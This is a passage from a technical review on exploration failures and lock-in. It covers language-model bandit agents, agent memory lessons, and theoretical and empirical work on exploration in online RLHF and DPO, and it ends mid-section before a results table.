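Prompted exploration beat random choice in three of these four comparisons, so the HotpotQA result does not hold everywhere. MACE was best in all four. Its advantage could come partly from how it uses the features, since the prompted agents had the same information but no fixed method for combining it. The size of the bonus also mattered on HotpotQA, where a very small bonus led to higher regret than random choice, a medium one worked best, and a large one kept agents testing peers for too long.

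The benefit shrinks when the peers are similar. In a group of GPT-5, GPT-4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, MACE and prompted exploration had about the same regret on GPQA. MACE's accuracy was still higher, at 74.8% against 72.7% in the first half and 76.5% against 72.2% in the second. With 99 questions in each half, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

### Why training can increase lock-in

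Developers could instead train a model to explore. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on many five-option bandit problems, each 50 rounds long. After training, the weights stayed fixed and the models again learned only from their prompts.

They compared four kinds of training. In supervised training, the model learned from worked examples of UCB calculations. The other three used reinforcement learning. One rewarded the model for the points it won, one for choosing options with high true averages, and one for making the same choice as UCB. The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter models performed over 64 runs of 300 rounds.

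| Model or rule | Average reward per round | Rounds on the best option | Runs without the best option after round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0 |
| Trained on points won | 1.01 | 79.8% | 3 |
| Trained on true averages | 1.01 | 81.1% | 4 |
| Trained on worked UCB examples | 1.05 | 81.3% | 4 |
| Trained to match UCB's choices | 1.05 | 85.7% | 6 |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 3 |
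| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 78.5% | 0 |
| Greedy | 1.01 | 71.7% | 16 |

All the trained models earned more than the untrained one, but they also abandoned the best option in some runs, which the untrained model never did. The counts are small, so while six runs to none is unlikely to be chance, three to none could be. The untrained model avoided these suffix failures largely because it took the option with the highest average in only 65% of rounds, so it kept returning to the best option as well as to bad ones.

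Average reward penalizes lock-in only weakly. The greedy rule stopped choosing the best option in a quarter of its runs and still earned as much reward per round as Thompson sampling, probably because the option it settled on was often nearly as good. A model trained on average reward can therefore improve its score by committing sooner, even if it gets much less reward in a few runs.

Copying UCB does not solve this. UCB itself chose the option with the highest average in 83% of the first 50 rounds. A model that always took that option would earn roughly 83% of the reward for matching UCB without calculating any bonus. Chen and colleagues found that the model wrote down the correct UCB formula early in training but made arithmetic mistakes with it. It later moved to a simpler formula that favours exploitation, which appeared in 98% of its explanations:

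score = average reward + C × √(ln(n + 1) / n)

Here n is the number of times the agent has tried that option, and C sets the size of the bonus. In UCB, the bonus for a neglected option keeps growing because the logarithm contains the total number of rounds, whereas the bonus in the learned formula changes only when the agent tries the option again.

Suppose C is 0.5, as in the UCB rule that served as teacher, and an option gave −0.5 on its only try while the alternative averages 0.5. UCB would try the first option again around round 125. Under the learned formula, that option's score stays at −0.08 however long the run lasts, so the agent returns to it only if the alternative's score falls below that. The model sometimes departed from its formula, but in more than 86% of those cases it took the option with the highest average.

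The three UCB runs in the last column count as suffix failures but not as lock-in, because UCB would have returned to the best option in a longer run.

### Beliefs the model brings with it

A language model has beliefs about options before it tries any of them. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested this with three options whose rewards were fixed at 75, 50 and 25 points. A single try therefore revealed an option's true value, and bad luck could not mislead the agent.

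They named the options with either random strings or the labels "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". The labels matched the payouts in the helpful version, but in the misleading version the worst option was called "Highest" and the best "Lowest". The table gives regret from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst). UCB scored 0.15.

| Model | Random names | Helpful labels | Misleading labels |
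|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

When the options had misleading names, Qwen and OLMo kept choosing the worst one because its name suggested it was the best. In the clothing recommendation task, OLMo's regret reached 1.00, which means it never tried anything else in any run. Gemini was less affected, but its regret rose to 0.56 in the clothing task when the misleading names drew on general knowledge instead of stating a rank.

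These errors resemble those of a starting policy that rarely tries one of its options. Warning the model that names might mislead increased exploration only slightly, but adding an instruction to explore increased it substantially. When the names were helpful, both prompts usually raised regret, because the model's first guess had been right.

In a separate test, Austin and colleagues forced the agent to begin with the option whose name it favoured and varied the first reward between −2 and 2. Qwen and OLMo were much more likely to try something else after a reward below zero. In the main experiment, they also explored more when the three rewards were −25, −50 and −75, even though the gaps between the options were the same. The models seem to treat zero as the line between a good result and a bad one. An agent could therefore stay with a poor option because its reward is small but positive,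 and never learn that the others give more. Austin and colleagues ran each main condition only ten times, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones.

### How people compare

To explore well, an agent must choose useful evidence and draw the right conclusion from it. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) measured these skills separately. One of four buttons showed red 90% of the time and the other three showed red half the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player had to name the unusual button. Presses earned nothing, so players had no reason to avoid a button that had disappointed them.

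The 46 people who finished the task were right in about 61% of games, compared with 67.8% for the best possible strategy. GPT-5 mini, the best model, did about as well as people. Compared with the best strategy, people lost 1.5 percentage points by choosing evidence poorly and 5.8 by drawing wrong conclusions. Models using extended reasoning lost an average of 5.1 points by choosing evidence poorly and 2.9 by drawing wrong conclusions.

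The best strategy here is to keep pressing the available button that currently seems most likely to be the unusual one. The models' weakness was that they did this less consistently than people, not that they committed too early. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5's presses barely depended on what it had seen.

Guiomar and colleagues estimated how much weight each model gave to early and late evidence, and found that some models relied too heavily on early results. One was the open model gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort. In one example game, it continued to favour button C after the evidence had shifted to A, whereas at high effort it switched to A. More exploration would not have helped, because the model already had the evidence it needed but used it badly.

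### When a failure enters long-term memory

After a task, many agents write a short lesson that they read in later sessions. A lesson written after an unlucky failure could become a lasting rule based on a chance outcome.

Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested this on 11 recent models in 256 invented tasks. In each task, the agent chose between two tools. A log of at least 180 past runs per tool showed that one worked 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In the key condition, a scripted earlier run had used the better tool and failed by chance. The model wrote a lesson about that run, then a new session of the same model read the log, the run's result and the lesson before choosing a tool.

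The failure should have made almost no difference, because one more failure lowers the success rate of a tool with 216 successes in 240 runs from 90% to only 89.6%. Yet the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced it. The failure itself appeared in every session, so the difference came from the lesson.

The effect varied widely between models. It was clear in six (Kimi K3, Grok 4.7, Mistral Large 4, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max) and reached 35 percentage points in the most affected model. It was below 10 points for GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and the three Claude 5.5 models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Averaged over all models, it was about 4 points when the log included a statement that failures were independent and 18 when it did not. Without that statement, avoiding the tool is easier to defend,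 because a recent failure might mean that something has broken.

Lessons written after the worse tool succeeded by luck showed no comparable effect, although the test could not rule out some harm. Two changes to the instructions for writing lessons also helped. Telling the model to judge a decision by what was known beforehand reduced the error rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instruction after successes and failures, and letting the model say that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%.

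Nakayashiki tested only one choice after one lesson, so it does not show lock-in. Its results suggest that agents would usually correct the error in this setting. The agents still chose the better tool 88% of the time, and when their latest run with that tool had succeeded, the same lesson led them to choose the worse tool in only 0.2% of cases. An agent with no log, or with several such lessons in memory, might recover less easily.

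An agent that can refuse work has fewer chances to correct a wrong belief about its ability. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offered models nine coding contracts in a row, each worth $1 for success and −$1 for failure. A model that declined a contract did not learn whether it would have succeeded. Claude Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell sharply. This caution may not have been a mistake, because the models could solve only half the tasks, so accepting every contract would have earned nothing on average.

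Memories of failure can also make an agent try more options. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) compared agents with no memory, with memories of failures, with memories of successes, and with both. Failure memories mainly widened the range of tools the agents used, while success memories helped them finish in fewer steps. All three groups with memories gave more accurate final answers than the group without.

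Other agents repeat failed actions too often. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that after a tool call failed, six small models became more likely to write the same call again, mainly because its text was now in the prompt to copy. They repeated it exactly in 19% of cases. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), agents retried visual puzzles after reaching a dead end, and 79% of the retries ended in exactly the same dead end. In their notes, the agents blamed problems such as a click that had not registered, and never proposed a different plan.

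An outdated memory can also mislead an agent. *Experience Rot* (2026) gave six models tasks that depended on information from earlier ones. When that information was still valid, the models succeeded 97% to 100% of the time. When it had changed, success fell to 46% after one earlier task of the same kind, 33% after three and 26% after ten. The records were correct when the agents made them, so the failures did not come from bad luck. More experience made the change harder to notice, just as a bandit learner's long record can hide a recent improvement.

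## Can online preference collection miss the best response?

Online preference collection can miss the best response for longer than any practical training run. In online RLHF, developers collect comparisons in rounds rather than all in advance. In each round, the current model writes new responses, people or another model compare them, and developers retrain the model. If the model has nearly stopped producing a good response, that response appears in almost no new comparisons, so its low rating persists. The KL penalty, weighted by β, keeps the response's probability above zero, so the error isn't permanent, but for small β the wait for a correction grows exponentially in 1/β.

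### How comparisons change the policy

Most of the theory assumes the *Bradley–Terry model*. Each response y has a hidden reward r(y), and a person prefers A to B with probability

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A wins half the time if the two rewards are equal, 55% of the time if its reward is 0.2 higher, and 73% of the time if its reward is 1 higher.

The fitted reward r̂ is the reward function that makes the observed choices most likely. It maximises

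sum over all comparisons of ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

The policy with the highest expected fitted reward minus the KL penalty is then

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z

where π_ref is the reference policy and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so a pair of identical responses carries no information. A small β also greatly magnifies the fitted differences, as it does with competing solution methods in RLVR.

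### An unlucky batch of labels

Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B equal probability, β = 0.1, and A's true reward is 0.2 higher than B's. In the first batch, A is compared with B 11 times and wins only three. The chance of A winning three or fewer is about 6%. The reward model fitted to these comparisons puts A's reward 0.98 below B's, since ln(3/8) = −0.98.

With a gap of exactly −1, A's probability falls from 50% to 1/(1 + e¹⁰), or about 0.000045. What happens next depends on where the next pairs come from:

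- If the current policy writes both responses, a pair contains both A and B with probability 2 × 0.000045, or about once in 11,000 rounds.
- If the current policy writes one response and the reference policy writes the other, half of all pairs contain both.

Under the first scheme, the policy falls short of the best penalised reward by about 0.21 points a round, or a total of 2,300 points by the time the next informative pair arrives.

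The asymmetry of the hot stove effect appears here too. When A has three wins and eight losses, the average wait for the next informative pair is about 9,100 rounds. The following wait is about 510 rounds if A wins that comparison and 29,500 if it loses.

Overvaluation is also harder to correct than in an ordinary bandit problem, where a player who overrates a slot machine keeps playing it and sees that it pays less than expected. If a policy overrates B, it keeps comparing B with itself, and those comparisons give no information about whether B is overrated.

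The size of the problem depends strongly on β. The table keeps the fitted gap at −1.

| β | A's probability | Average wait, both responses from the current policy | Average wait, one response from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 2.5 rounds | 2 rounds |
| 0.2 | 0.67% | 75 rounds | 2 rounds |
| 0.1 | 0.0045% | 11,000 rounds | 2 rounds |
| 0.05 | 0.0000002% | 240 million rounds | 2 rounds |

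A larger first batch makes such a large error unlikely, and with 100 informative pairs a fitted gap of −1 is practically impossible. But the policy depends on the gap divided by β, so at β = 0.02 a fitted gap of −0.2 harms the policy just as much, and about 3% of batches of 100 would produce a gap that low or lower. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) cites 0.01 to 0.02 as the best values of β reported for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI. Those values cannot be compared directly with those in the table, because the scale of the rewards matters as much as β.

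The calculation also treats A and B in isolation. A real reward model shares its parameters across many prompts and responses, so other comparisons may raise A's fitted reward or lower it further, even if no one sees A again.

### When the reference policy rarely produces the best response

Taking one response in each pair from the reference policy solves the problem above only because that policy produces A half the time. If it produced A once in 1,000 responses, about one pair in 1,000 would be informative.

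Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that poor coverage of this kind can defeat *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). DPO trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best policy, so that each policy implies its own reward gaps:

implied gap between y and z = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β ln(π(z)/π_ref(z))

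DPO then chooses the policy whose implied gaps best fit the comparisons. In *online DPO*, the current policy generates both responses in each new pair.

Their Proposition 2.1 uses two responses with rewards of 1 and ½. The reference policy produces the better one with probability e^(−1/(8β)), and the learner chooses between only two candidate policies, the reference policy and the best one. For β below about 0.087, there is a constant probability that online DPO stays at least 1/8 short of the best penalised reward for

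½ × e^(1/(8β)) rounds

In the proof, the learner starts with the reference policy, so the first pair almost certainly contains the worse response twice. Every policy implies a gap of zero between a response and itself, so both candidate policies fit this pair equally well and the learner may keep the reference policy. The same thing happens in the next round. Over the stated number of rounds, the better response never appears in about 37% of runs.

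| β | Reference probability of the better response | Rounds covered by the proposition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.2% | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.19% | 259 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004% | 134,000 |

In this example, the learner misses the best response because its starting policy almost never samples it, not because any label is misleading. Fresh labels would therefore not help, and neither would more labels on the pairs the learner already has.

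The proposition's exponential growth depends on Xie and colleagues making the reference policy worse as β falls. If the reference policy stays the same, a smaller β does not lengthen the wait for the better response to first appear. It does increase how much the learner loses by waiting, because a weak penalty makes it worthwhile to move far towards a response that the reference policy hardly ever gives.

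### A bonus for moving away from familiar responses

The two candidates in this example tie, and online DPO has no reason to prefer the unfamiliar one. Xie and colleagues' method, exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), adds a term that breaks the tie. It chooses the policy that minimises

α × [sum of ln π(ỹ)] − [sum of ln σ(implied gap between winner and loser)]

Here ỹ stands for the reference policy's responses, and α sets the strength of the bonus. The first part is lower for policies that give little probability to those responses, and the second part is the ordinary DPO loss. XPO therefore favours policies that would respond differently from the reference policy, unless they fit the comparisons poorly. In each round, the current policy writes one response and the reference policy writes the other.

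With β = 0.02, the best policy gives the worse response a probability of about 7 in a billion. If both responses in the first pair are the worse one, the best policy and the reference policy have equal DPO losses, but the bonus term is −18.75α for the best policy and about −0.002α for the reference policy. XPO therefore switches to the best policy in round 2, whereas with online DPO the better response would take about 260 rounds on average to appear.

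The better response then loses its first real comparison 38% of the time. When it loses and α is 0.001, that one label outweighs the bonus, and the learner goes back to the reference policy. But each further pair of identical responses adds about 0.019 to the best policy's advantage, so the learner tries it again after about 15 rounds in total. As with UCB1, the incentive to try an option grows the longer the learner goes without trying it.

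Xie and colleagues prove that XPO needs on the order of

C × ln(number of candidate policies) / g²

comparisons to come within g of the best penalised reward, if the list of candidates includes the best policy. C is the *coverability* of the list, which measures how well a single, ideally chosen sampling policy could cover all the candidates. In the example, an even mixture of the two candidates gives every response at least half the probability that either candidate gives it, so C is at most 2. The reference policy covers the best policy far less well. At β = 0.02, the best policy produces the better response about 520 times as often.

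The guarantee from Xie and colleagues weakens as the range of possible rewards, R, grows. Their bound on the shortfall includes a factor that grows as e^(2R), because a comparison between a very good and a very bad response has a nearly certain result and so gives little information about the exact gap. The training objective also becomes harder to minimise as β shrinks.

They warn that if the current policy generates both responses, the learner can fail to explore when β is small, even if the reference policy has good coverage, as in the calculation with A and B. But their training runs used the current policy for both responses, with β = 0.1, so those runs do not test the version the theorem covers.

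### The case for sampling without a bonus

Other theorists argue that the KL penalty already provides enough exploration. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study *greedy sampling*, in which the learner fits a reward and uses the matching policy. They prove that regret, measured in reward minus the KL penalty, grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Unlike a greedy bandit learner, this policy still gives lower-rated responses some probability.

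The argument rests on two effects of the penalty. First, the penalty limits how far any policy can move. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every response keeps at least e^(−1/β) of its reference probability. At β = 1 that is 37%, so no response can disappear after a few bad labels.

Second, small errors in the fitted reward cause very little loss. In an ordinary bandit problem, a small error can switch the learner from the best option to another one. With a penalty, it shifts the probabilities slightly, and the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, and β = 1. An error of 0.1 in the fitted gap then loses about 0.00125 points, and an error of 0.05 loses a quarter of that. After t comparisons, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so the total loss grows like 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …,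 which is logarithmic in the number of rounds.

Greedy sampling is attractive in practice because it needs no measure of uncertainty, which is hard to calculate for a language model. Wu and colleagues also simulated problems with six responses and β = 1, in which greedy sampling learned at a similar speed to methods with an exploration bonus but had slightly higher regret.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) reaches a stronger conclusion under a less demanding criterion. It checks only whether the fitted reward ranks the best response first, not whether the learner has found the right probability for every response. Under the paper's assumptions, the total expected loss from wrong top choices stays below a fixed limit however long the learner runs, even though the current policy writes both responses being compared.

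The proof begins with a minimum gap between the best response and the next best. Any reward function that ranks the wrong response first must predict people's choices at least a fixed amount worse than the true function does. The chance that such a function fits the data best falls exponentially with the number of rounds. Added over all rounds, these chances have a finite total, as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … adds up to 1.

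On-policy sampling may also improve its coverage during training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) argues that a first batch of comparisons moves the policy towards better responses, so the second batch covers those responses better. According to the paper, online DPO gets this benefit without an exploration bonus.

### Are the two sides in conflict?

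The positive theorems assume that the true reward function is on the learner's list of candidates and that the reference policy gives some probability to every response that matters. Kang's result also requires the minimum gap for every reward function on the list, not only the true one. Under these assumptions the proofs hold for any β above zero, but the bound they give on the loss depends heavily on β.

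Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) work out this dependence for the Bradley–Terry model in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*. The regret bound for greedy sampling contains the factor e^(2/β)/β, while the corresponding factor for a method with an exploration bonus is 1/β.

| β | Factor for greedy sampling | Factor with an exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 109 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 billion | 10 |
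| 0.02 | about 10⁴⁵ | 50 |

Besides these factors, the bound with a bonus contains the *eluder dimension*, which measures how often new data can surprise a learner that considers many possible reward functions. Wang and colleagues' bound for greedy sampling instead contains the logarithm of the number of rounds. Greedy sampling therefore has the better guarantee when the penalty is strong and the list of reward functions is complicated, while a bonus has the better one when the penalty is weak.

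A small simulation with three responses, using direct rewards instead of comparisons, varied 1/β from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling had much lower regret at small and moderate values of 1/β, but the method with a bonus overtook it as 1/β grew and the penalty weakened. With a weak penalty, the greedy policy sometimes stayed on inferior responses.

Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor in their upper bound is necessary. Xie and colleagues' example shows that some exponential factor is needed. The example meets Wu and colleagues' assumptions if the learner's list of reward functions includes the true one and one that rates both responses equally. As long as the learner keeps the reference policy, it makes no difference which policy writes which response. Greedy sampling can then lose at least 1/8 of a point per round for ½ × e^(1/(8β)) rounds, in about 37% of runs. A logarithmic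 bound that covers this case must contain a factor that grows roughly as fast as that number of rounds.

The same reasoning explains why *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* requires the first batch to be about as large as a measure of how poorly the reference policy covers the best policy. A policy can improve its own coverage only after the best response has appeared. In Xie and colleagues' example, a batch of the required size is exponentially large.

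Kang's limit on the total loss can also be very high. Suppose the reward model considers only two reward functions. In the true one, A leads by 0.2, and in the other, B leads by 1. These meet Kang's conditions because each has a clear best response. If B wins the first informative comparison, which happens 45% of the time, the learner adopts the wrong function. With β = 0.1 and both responses from the current policy, it then waits about 11,000 rounds for another informative pair and loses 0.2 points in each. The expected loss from this event alone is about 990 points, compared with about 0.2 points at β = 1. Both totals are finite, as Kang proves.

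Kang's formula for the limit is even more sensitive, growing roughly as e^(8B/β), where B is the largest fitted reward after subtracting the reference policy's average. In this example B is 0.5, so at β = 0.1 the factor is about 2 × 10¹⁷. That is much more than the learner loses, so the formula is of little use for estimating the typical loss.

Kang's simulations used β between ⅓ and 1, where the exponential factors are modest. The top-ranked response was right in almost every situation well before round 100. But Kang required a problem with a clear best response in all 20,000 situations, and the first with a gap of at least 0.2 was the 47th randomly generated problem. The reward was also a weighted sum of features shared by all responses, so every comparison between different responses could improve the estimates for the others. These results support greedy sampling when the penalty is fairly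 strong and coverage is good, but they don't show whether it works when the penalty is weak.

A weak penalty makes learning harder for every method. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves that with K options and T rounds, once the penalty strength β falls below about √(K/T)/ln K, any algorithm has regret of at least order √(KT) on some problem. With 10 options and 10,000 rounds, that threshold is about 0.014. Exploration can remove the exponential delay, but it cannot keep regret logarithmic when the penalty is this weak.

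### Exploration that compares the wrong pairs

An exploration bonus can itself cause a long delay if it sends the learner to the wrong comparisons. Li and Yan demonstrate this for VPO, a method that Cen and colleagues proposed in 2024. VPO chooses the reward function that maximises

fit to the comparisons + α × (best achievable lead over a calibration policy)

where the lead includes the KL penalty. The *calibration policy* is a fixed point of comparison, needed because comparisons reveal only differences. The current policy writes both responses.

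Li and Yan's example has three responses. A has a true reward of 1, while B and C have 0. The reference policy produces each a third of the time, so coverage is good. Suppose the calibration policy always gives A, fitted rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and β = 0.1.

The first pair misses A with probability 4/9. The labels then compare only B and C, so they don't constrain A's reward. The bonus favors a large lead over A, so VPO sets A's reward to 0 and the higher of the other two to 1. A's probability drops to at most 0.0045%, and the next pair almost certainly misses A again. The learner is still uncertain about how B and C compare with A, but the bonus leads it to compare B and C with each other.

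Li and Yan prove that with probability at least 16%, VPO remains at least half a point short of the best penalised reward for ½ × e^(1/β) rounds, or about 11,000 here. The result holds for any bonus strength α, so tuning the bonus does not help. A learner without the bonus that set A's unknown reward halfway, at 0.5, and B's at 1 would have seen a pair containing A about once in 75 rounds. The example depends on a calibration policy that gives the best response more than half the time. With a poor one, the bonus would not push A's reward down in this way.

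This failure happens because a term meant to encourage exploration pushes the learner away from A. Bad luck with labels and a poor reference policy don't cause it. It otherwise resembles the failure of a natural-gradient learner that commits to the first action it happens to draw.

XPO and a similar method, SELM, avoid this particular trap because the reference policy writes one response in each pair. In the example, a third of those responses would be A. But Li and Yan show that a fixed partner can also be uninformative. Their second example can be worked with these numbers:

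| Response | True reward | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.01% |
| B | 8 | 0.01% |
| C | 0 | 99.98% |

The reference policy nearly always supplies C, and both A and B beat C more than 99.9% of the time. The learner quickly learns that both are better than C, gives both the maximum reward of 10 and divides its responses evenly between them. It seldom compares A with B directly, and after 1,000 rounds about nine runs in ten have never done so. With β = 0.1, this even split loses about 0.9 points of penalised reward per round.

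Li and Yan's general result for this design guarantees a shortfall of only 0.01 with probability at least 1/64, here for up to 10,000 rounds. This is weaker than the result for VPO. It is consistent with Xie and colleagues' theorem, whose factor of e^(2R) is about 485 million when rewards range from 0 to 10.

Li and Yan's method remedies this by updating the policy used for comparison. In each round, the previous policy generates one response and the current policy generates the other. The bonus then measures a response's lead over the current policy instead of over a fixed one.

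In the first example, suppose B wins the first comparison with C and the policy moves to B. The bonus now favours any response that might have a large lead over B. The data already include a loss for C, but if A has not appeared, they contain no evidence against it. The learner therefore gives A a high reward and moves to it. The next comparison is between B, from the previous policy, and A, from the new one. This is the comparison the learner lacked, and A wins it 73% of the time.

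In the second example, once two successive policies both split their responses between A and B, half of the pairs compare A with B. A wins 88% of these comparisons, so after ten of them it would be ahead more than 99% of the time.

Li and Yan prove that the regret of this method grows no faster than T^((β+1)/(β+2)), multiplied by a factor that depends only polynomially on the number of responses and the range of rewards. The exponent is 0.52 at β = 0.1 and 0.67 at β = 1. The bound also contains a factor κ^β, where κ measures how strongly the reference policy is weighted against responses that people prefer. With κ = 10,000 and β = 0.1, this factor is only 2.5.

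The method's guaranteed rate gets slower as β rises, but greedy sampling already has logarithmic regret and modest constants when β is large. The method is therefore most useful when the penalty is weak. Its theorem covers a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, and its bound grows with the length of that list. A language model can write so many different responses to one prompt that the bound isn't a practical guide to how many comparisons the method would need.

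## Does deliberate exploration improve preference training?

Deliberate exploration can greatly reduce the number of comparisons that preference training needs. In the largest reported gain, a method that included exploration needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match ordinary training on 200,000. But no experiment has yet shown that a few unlucky early labels cause a lasting error in preference training, or that exploration corrects one.

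### Asking about the most disputed pair

In an early experiment, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*) used exploration to improve only the reward model and kept the language model, Gemini Nano, fixed. For each prompt, Gemini Nano generated 100 responses, an exploration rule picked two, and a larger model simulated a person's choice between them. At test time, the system generated 100 new responses and returned the one with the highest score from the reward model.

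The best rule was double Thompson sampling, which makes two random draws from the reward model's beliefs and compares the top response from each draw. Averaged over five random seeds, it needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the level that random pairs reached after 30,000. Another rule picked the pair whose outcome was most uncertain. It did very well at first but later fell far behind, possibly because it used comparisons on responses that were unlikely to be the best.

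In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained the language model as well, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 training prompts. They simulated the person with a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. The win rate is the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that this simulator chooses the trained model's answer over the original model's.

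They compared four methods:

| Method | Which model writes the responses | When training takes place | Which two responses the simulator compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original model | Once, after all the choices are in | A random pair |
| Periodic | The latest retrained model | From scratch after every 25,600 choices | A random pair |
| Online | The current model | After every 64 choices | Two of 16, at random |
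| Online with information-directed exploration | The current model | After every 64 choices | The most disputed two of 16 |

The last method adds 100 small networks to the reward model to find the pair on which their predictions differ most. Each network combines a random part that never changes with a part that learns from the choices so far. The random parts make the predictions for a pair differ until the learned parts have enough relevant choices to compensate.

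Sixteen responses make 120 pairs. For each pair, each of the 100 networks predicts the probability that a person would prefer the first response, and the method selects the pair whose predictions have the largest variance. If all the predictions are 50%, the variance is zero, and another choice would add little because the pair is already known to be a toss-up. If half the predictions are 10% and half are 90%, the variance is 0.16, and a person's choice is strong evidence against half of the networks.

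One prompt was to classify a comment about water-rich vegetables as positive or negative. The least disputed pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most disputed was "positive" and "Neutral." Selecting pairs at random wastes some labels on near-copies like the first pair.

The exploring method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices would match a billion offline, a 1,000-fold gain. For this they fitted the curve

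win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to each method, where n is the number of choices and a and b are fitted constants. This extends the offline curve 5,000 times beyond its data. If the offline exponent b were just 10% larger beyond 200,000 choices, the projected gain would fall to about 460. The formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%, whereas the curves in the 2024 experiment appeared to level off.

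### What produced the gain

The tenfold gain over offline training came from a method that differs from it in several ways, including its use of fresh data. The periodic method trains much like the offline one, except that its later responses come from improved models, and it did much better. This is good evidence that on-policy data helps.

The online method makes further changes, including an *affirmative nudge*, which adds a small constant to the training signal for both responses in a pair. If the reward model gives one response a 60% chance of beating the other, their signals before the nudge are +0.1 and −0.1. A constant of 0.01 changes them to +0.11 and −0.09. Without the nudge, online training improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. Stopping early or learning more slowly also avoided the deterioration, but gave lower win rates.

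The nudge works like a lower baseline in a policy-gradient method and is not a form of exploration. In the experiment by Chung and colleagues, a lower baseline led some learners to settle on a worse action.

The comparison between the two online methods comes closest to isolating the effect of exploration. They differ in how they choose pairs and in the shape of the reward model's final layers, but the different layers did not help the other methods. Exploration raised the win rate further. But Asghari and colleagues show the win rates only as curves and report no repeated runs, so how much of the tenfold gain comes from exploration is unclear.

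The exploring method selects pairs by uncertainty, much like the rule that did worse in 2024. It probably performs better because the language model now improves too. As the model stops writing poor responses, fewer of the uncertain pairs contain them.

This kind of exploration can only choose among responses that the model writes. In the earlier example of an unlucky batch of labels with β = 0.1, drawing 16 responses instead of two would shorten the average wait for an informative pair from about 11,000 rounds to about 1,400, but the wait would still grow exponentially as β falls.

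### Bonuses for neglected responses

Other methods, such as XPO, add an exploration bonus to online DPO. Two more recent methods begin with criticisms of such bonuses.

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that earlier exploration bonuses, as formulated in theory, fail to encourage exploration. These bonuses favour reward functions under which the best policy would achieve a high penalised reward. But adding 1 point to every response's reward increases the bonus without changing the best policy or the fit to the comparison data, since both depend only on differences between rewards. They prove that with a KL penalty, training with this bonus gives the same policies as training without it. With some other penalties, the bonus favours responses that the reference policy already gives often.

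This criticism applies more to the general theory than to the methods in use. XPO, VPO and SELM use modified formulas that avoid the problem, and Li and colleagues show that these formulas are special cases of their General Exploratory Bonus (GEB).

In its simplest form, GEB pushes down the probability of each response in proportion to how often the reference policy gives it, so rare responses gain probability. In practice, Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to responses that lost a comparison, to avoid pushing down the winners. GEB could therefore push a good response down further if it loses early by bad luck.

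Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue instead that earlier bonuses rely on averages over the current policy, which are hard to estimate from limited comparisons. They warn that after sparse feedback, the policy may abandon a region that contains good responses, and the mistake may last for many rounds. This closely resembles the hot stove effect, but they present it as motivation and do not test it.

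Their method, DEPO, keeps track of the kinds of comparison already in the data. It represents each response by 512 numbers computed from the reference model's internal activity, and each pair by the difference ψ between its two lists. The uncertainty about a pair is

√(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ), where V = λI + the sum of ψψᵀ over past pairs

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive constant. Suppose λ = 1 and the learner has made 99 comparisons in one direction, each with a ψ of length 1. Another pair with the same ψ has an uncertainty of 1/√100 = 0.1, while a pair of the same length in an untried direction has an uncertainty of 1. DEPO also rescales the bonus to keep it constant for a typical pair, so the bonus for a neglected direction grows as most directions become familiar, as it does in UCB1.

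Both studies ran three rounds of training and used a reward model as the judge. The table shows their main results with a KL penalty. GEB's results are ranges across its three variants.

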